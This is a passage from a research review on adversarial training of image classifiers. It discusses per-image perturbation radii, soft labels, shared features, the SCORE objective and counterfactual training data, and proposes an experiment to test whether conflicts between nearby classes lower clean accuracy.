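The attacks are the same size as the fixed radius. The gain in clean accuracy came with little loss of robustness on CIFAR-10, but with a 13-point drop in accuracy under attack on ImageNet. A wider CIFAR-10 network improved on both measures, to about 91% on clean images and 46.5% under attack. However, it did worse than its fixed-radius counterpart against perturbations made for a separately trained copy, so it may not have been more robust.

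The average radius rose to about 11, above the usual 8, so smaller perturbations overall do not explain the higher clean accuracy. It matters which images get the small radii. Balaji and colleagues looked at some of these images and found many ambiguous ones that a perturbation of 16/255 visibly turned into another class.

This fits the hypothesis, but the rule shrinks an image's radius whenever an attack succeeds, whatever the reason. The image may lie near a real member of another class, have a wrong label, look unlike the rest of its class or be too hard for a small network to fit. Under each of these explanations, clean accuracy should rise when training requires less robustness on such images. Step 6 makes a further change by leaving misclassified images unperturbed. Comparing the final radii with CE distances would at least show how often a small radius goes with a close counterfactual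 example.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, worked directly with an image's margin $d_\theta(x,y)$, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network wrong. They minimize

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}} J_\theta(x_j,y_j)$$

where $J_\theta$ is an ordinary classification loss. The first sum pushes the boundary away from correctly classified images until their margins reach $d_{\max}$. The second trains on misclassified images without perturbing them. To find a margin, the method runs PGD once and then searches along the direction of that perturbation for the point where the answer changes.

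This objective treats a close pair differently than training with a fixed radius does. Suppose a cat and a dog are 1 unit apart, $d_{\max}$ is at least 1, and the boundary crosses the line between them. Along that line their two margins add up to 1 wherever the boundary lies, so the pair doesn't push the network to ignore the differences between them. Ding and colleagues report that their networks match the best fixed-radius ones without anyone having to choose the radius. But *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) notes that the method did not improve on ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack. Neither result shows whether confidence recovers near counterfactual examples.

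Some methods change the radius and the label together. *CAT* (2020), short for customized adversarial training, does so because a network should not be certain of an image that an attack has pushed to the boundary. According to *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024), CAT sets each image's radius to the smallest at which an attack succeeds. Images with a larger radius get softer labels. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead sets the radius by the image's rank in confidence. This method is unsuitable as a test here because confidence then determines the treatment and is also the outcome being measured.

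### Softer labels for perturbed images

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that giving a perturbed image the clean image's label introduces wrong labels, because a perturbation can change how probable each class is. Suppose each perturbed cat image has a 90% chance of truly being a cat. If all of them keep the label "cat", about 10% of those labels are wrong, even though the class probabilities for each image shifted only slightly.

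They also prove a lower limit on the share of wrong labels, $p_e$. Leaving out sampling error, it is

$$p_e \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here $q$ is the average true probability of the assigned class on clean images, $L$ caps how fast that probability changes, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are its smallest and largest curvature. If every clean image has an unambiguous label, $q = 1$ and the limit is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the probability curves upwards in every direction around an image. For unambiguous images, the evidence therefore has to come from experiments.

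In one experiment, Dong and colleagues used a robust classifier to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then ran ordinary training on the fixed perturbed images. With perturbations of 16/255, the test error began to rise late in training. It did not rise when they trained on clean images, or on images with random noise as large as 80/255. They conclude that the perturbation has to alter the class probabilities to cause this overfitting. But Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment showed that perturbations can contain class information that people cannot see, and the comparison with random noise does not separate that information from a visible change of class.

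Their remedy trains one robust classifier as a teacher and a second one on softened labels:

$$\tilde y = \lambda\, f_{\text{teacher}}(x';\,T) + (1-\lambda)\, y$$

The temperature $T$ divides the teacher's scores before the softmax, and $\lambda$ sets the teacher's share of the label. On CIFAR-10 the method used $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$ because these values best predicted the labels of perturbed validation images.

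| Labels | Clean accuracy, most robust stage | Clean accuracy, end of training | Accuracy under attack, most robust stage | Accuracy under attack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 82.7% | 84.9% | 47.4% | 41.4% |
| Softened | 84.3% | 84.5% | 49.1% | 48.8% |

Softened labels almost eliminated the drop in accuracy under attack late in training, but final accuracy on clean images was slightly lower than with copied labels. Label noise therefore explains this overfitting much better than it explains errors on clean images.

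In the two-image conflict, correct soft labels would remove the problem. A point halfway between a cat and a dog would get the label "50% cat, 50% dog" whichever image the attack started from, and the network could classify both clean images with full confidence. But a robust teacher may not supply such labels. If it ignores the ears, it will label a dog-like perturbation of a cat "cat", and the student will learn the same invariance. Labels from people would avoid this. Soft labels also lower confidence directly, because a network that fits a label of 80% outputs a probability of 80%, so confidence alone would be a poor measure of success.

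### Features that several classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose a different reason why soft labels help. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so wheels raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, but they also help to tell the car from a ship or a frog. According to this account, a model in adversarial training first learns such shared features and later drops them to reduce the training loss further.

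To measure this, they multiplied each internal feature's activity by its weight in the score for the true class. They averaged the resulting lists over the attacked test images of each class and computed the cosine similarity between every two classes. The sum of the positive similarities, which cannot exceed 90 for ten classes, rose and then fell during training on CIFAR-10:

| Training radius (L-infinity) | Epoch 10 | Most robust stage | End of training |
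|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

At a radius of 8/255, accuracy under attack fell from 47.8% to 42.5% between the last two stages. At 2/255, similarity did not change markedly. It also stayed about the same with soft labels from a teacher, so Wei and colleagues credit those labels with preserving shared features.

Their artificial task has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every feature that is present has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the network gives weight $w_1$ to a class's own feature and $w_2$ to shared ones, the true class's lead over a rival under attack is

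$$w_1\,(x_{\text{own}} - 2\varepsilon) + w_2\,(x_{\text{shared}} - 2\varepsilon)$$

where $x_{\text{shared}}$ is the feature that the true class has and the rival lacks. The training loss depends on the strongest rival, so what matters is the smaller of two shared features, whose mean is $\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. Shared features therefore reduce the loss only if $\varepsilon$ is below $(\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi})/2$, whereas a class's own feature helps up to $\mu/2$. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, these limits are 0.36 and 0.5. Between them, training sets $w_2$ to zero, even though Wei and colleagues prove that some weight on shared features makes correct answers under attack more likely. They also prove that smoothing the labels raises the lower limit.

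This supports the idea that adversarial training can discard useful features, but not that it discards the ones the hypothesis is about. Losing the wheels makes it harder to tell a car from a ship, but not from a truck, which is the more likely counterfactual. The timing does not fit either, because clean accuracy rose late in training with copied labels in Dong and colleagues' experiment. If anything, the high similarity at the most robust stage fits the hypothesis better, since a network whose evidence for "cat" resembles its evidence for "dog" should be unsure of cats that look like dogs. Soft labels might then improve accuracy under attack while leaving confidence low near counterfactual examples.

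### Replacing the demand for a constant answer

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, changed the objective itself. Let $p_d(y|x)$ be the true class probabilities for an image and $p_\theta(y|x)$ the network's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. Ordinary adversarial training compares the network's answer at a perturbed image $x'$ with the truth at the original image $x$:

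$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\right]$$

Their alternative, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), compares it with the truth at the perturbed image:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\right]$$

Under the ordinary objective, even a network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a positive loss wherever those probabilities change within the radius. It can lower that loss by making its outputs vary less than the true probabilities do. Under SCORE, a network that outputs the true probabilities has zero loss. SCORE also removes the two-image conflict, because a point in both regions has the same target whichever image it came from.

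Nobody knows $p_d(y|x')$ for photographs, and the team's attempts to estimate the gradients they needed were too noisy. They therefore replaced KL with a distance $D$ between probability distributions and proved that

$$|R - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R + C$$

where $R$ is the ordinary objective measured with $D$, and $C$ is the average over images of the largest change in the true probabilities within the radius. Lowering $R$ thus also limits SCORE, but once $R$ falls below $C$, pushing it further raises the minimum possible SCORE. Pang and colleagues suggest this as another cause of late overfitting. Plain distances trained poorly, so their main experiments use the squared error:

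| CIFAR-10 network and training | Loss | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | KL | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | Squared error | 82.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | KL | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | Squared error | 83.5% | 49.4% |
| WideResNet-28, TRADES, 1 million generated images | KL | 86.0% | 60.7% |
| WideResNet-28, TRADES, 1 million generated images | Squared error | 88.6% | 61.0% |

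The radius is 8/255 throughout. Part of the gain in the last row comes from a weaker TRADES penalty. With a penalty weight of 6 instead of 3, the squared-error network reached only 86.6% on clean images.

These results do not test the hypothesis, because the squared-error loss still compares the answer at $x'$ with the label of $x$. In the two-image conflict, minimizing $w_A(1-q)^2 + w_B q^2$ gives $q = w_A$, the same compromise as the logarithmic loss. Pang and colleagues also assume, when they evaluate their networks, that the most probable true class never changes within the radius. Their diagnosis, that the network's probabilities are too flat even if its most probable class is right, is closer to the smoothness explanation.

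### Counterfactual examples as training data

The most direct way to teach a network the difference it ignores is to add counterfactual examples to the training set, labelled with their new class. Yeats tried this with TRADES in his dissertation and tracked the main training metrics as he added the examples. He gives no result from this experiment in the introduction, writing only that knowledge of the data's local structure offers promising ways to improve the trade-off. In the abstract, he calls the present loss of performance unnecessary.

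Adding counterfactual examples to the training set should have different effects under the two explanations. If the radius stays the same, adding a counterfactual example inside it makes a possible conflict actual, because the training set now contains both images. The network should then become *less* confident on the original. If the network merely lacked examples near the border between classes, the added examples should make it more confident.

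Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar experiment on MNIST. They used Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm to make 500 altered digits and asked ten people to label them. They tested on 100 digits that people had altered by hand.

| Training | Clean digits | Digits under attack (L-infinity 0.3) | Hand-altered digits, judged by human labels |
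|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with their old labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Attacked and altered digits together, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of image together recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on hand-altered digits but lowered accuracy under attack by 10 points. A conflict between the two kinds of training would explain this trade-off, because they train the network to give different answers to similar images. The trade-off could also occur because a small network has to divide its capacity between two tasks. With only 100 test digits, a difference of 13 points is also not very precise.

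The results on clean digits are more informative about the hypothesis. Accuracy was 96.2% after adversarial training and 96.0% after training on both kinds of image, so reducing excessive invariance did not reduce the errors on clean data. Accuracy rose to 99.0% when the network trained on the altered digits after adversarial training, but the network lost much of its robustness. Rauter and colleagues measured accuracy, so confidence on the clean digits could still have changed.

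Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with a different kind of perturbation. Instead of an ordinary adversarial example, they looked for an image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \gamma L(x',\tilde y) - \tau\,\hat q(x',\tilde y) + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_0$$

The terms keep the change small, push the classifier's prediction towards the target class $\tilde y$, favour images that are probable for that class under a density estimate $\hat q$, and limit the number of changed values.

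They tested the method on WaterBirds, a set of pictures in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. Standard networks partly rely on the background, so accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background is a useful measure. This accuracy was 65.0% after ordinary training, 56.6% and 61.7% after training on two kinds of PGD perturbation, and 76.1% after training on plausible counterfactuals. Random target labels break the link between background and label in all the relabelled sets, so breaking that link cannot by itself explain the advantage over PGD. The plausible changes apparently carried more information about the birds.

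The result suggests that small perturbations can contain meaningful features, as Yeats and colleagues also believe. But Sadiku and colleagues had to magnify the perturbations they illustrate 40 times to make them visible. A person would probably still see the original bird, so these are not counterfactual examples as Yeats and colleagues define them. The training also did not require the label to stay fixed within any radius, so there was no conflict to remove.

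Altmeyer and colleagues combine the two approaches in one loss. During training, their method searches for counterfactuals by following the network's gradient, and a search is finished when the network's confidence in the target class reaches a threshold. The method penalizes differences between finished counterfactuals and real members of the target class, and treats unfinished ones as adversarial examples. Across their experiments, counterfactuals became up to 90% less implausible and robustness improved. These results don't establish whether a conflict between true classes was the cause, because the method uses the network's confidence to decide which examples count as a new class and changes several terms of the loss at once.

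### An experiment with matched radii

None of these experiments compares images that have close counterfactual examples with images that are equally hard for other reasons. The per-image radius makes such a comparison possible. On CIFAR-10 with a training radius of 2, it could go as follows:

1. Train a robust classifier with the same radius for every image.
2. Select training images with a counterfactual example inside the radius, and have people confirm its new class. Call them the close group.
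3. Match each one with an image of the same class whose nearest counterfactual example is well outside the radius. The two should have equal confidence under the robust classifier, equal difficulty for standard networks that did not train on them, and equal distance to examples of their own class. These matches form the distant group.
4. Train a second classifier that differs only in the close group, where each image's radius is slightly less than half the distance to its nearest counterfactual example.
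5. Train a third classifier that gives those same reduced radii to the matched images in the distant group instead.

Let $c$ be the average confidence in the true class on a group's clean images. The result of interest is the difference between the two gains:

$$G = \big(c_{\text{close}}^{\text{reduced}} - c_{\text{close}}^{\text{fixed}}\big) - \big(c_{\text{distant}}^{\text{reduced}} - c_{\text{distant}}^{\text{fixed}}\big)$$

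If confidence rose from 55% to 75% in the close group and from 55% to 62% in the distant group, $G$ would be 13 percentage points. If the cause is a conflict between nearby classes, $G$ should be clearly positive. If the cause is difficulty or limited capacity, both groups should gain about equally, because a smaller radius makes any hard image easier to fit. The gains should also be about equal if the cause is smoothness, provided that images with equal confidence are about equally far from the classifier's boundary.

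A real dog close to a cat in the close group also needs a smaller radius, or its region may still cover the cat. If the dog and cat are both training images and lie within the radius of each other, the selection should include both, even where the generator missed the class change, because each image is evidence of a class change near the other. Test images would provide a further check, since the network cannot have memorized them. If the network had started using the ears again, its confidence should also rise on test images of cats that closely resemble dogs.

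A value of $G$ near zero would count against a conflict between particular images, but not against the version of the hypothesis in which many images share a vulnerable feature. If an attacker can reverse the ears in most pictures of cats, reducing the radius for a few of them will not make ears a useful feature for the classifier. Repeating the experiment with reduced radii for 10%, 30% and 50% of the training images would test this version. If it is right, confidence near counterfactual examples should recover once the feature is safe in enough images. When the same reductions are applied to equally hard images without close counterfactual examples, confidence should recover only at a larger percentage, or not at all.
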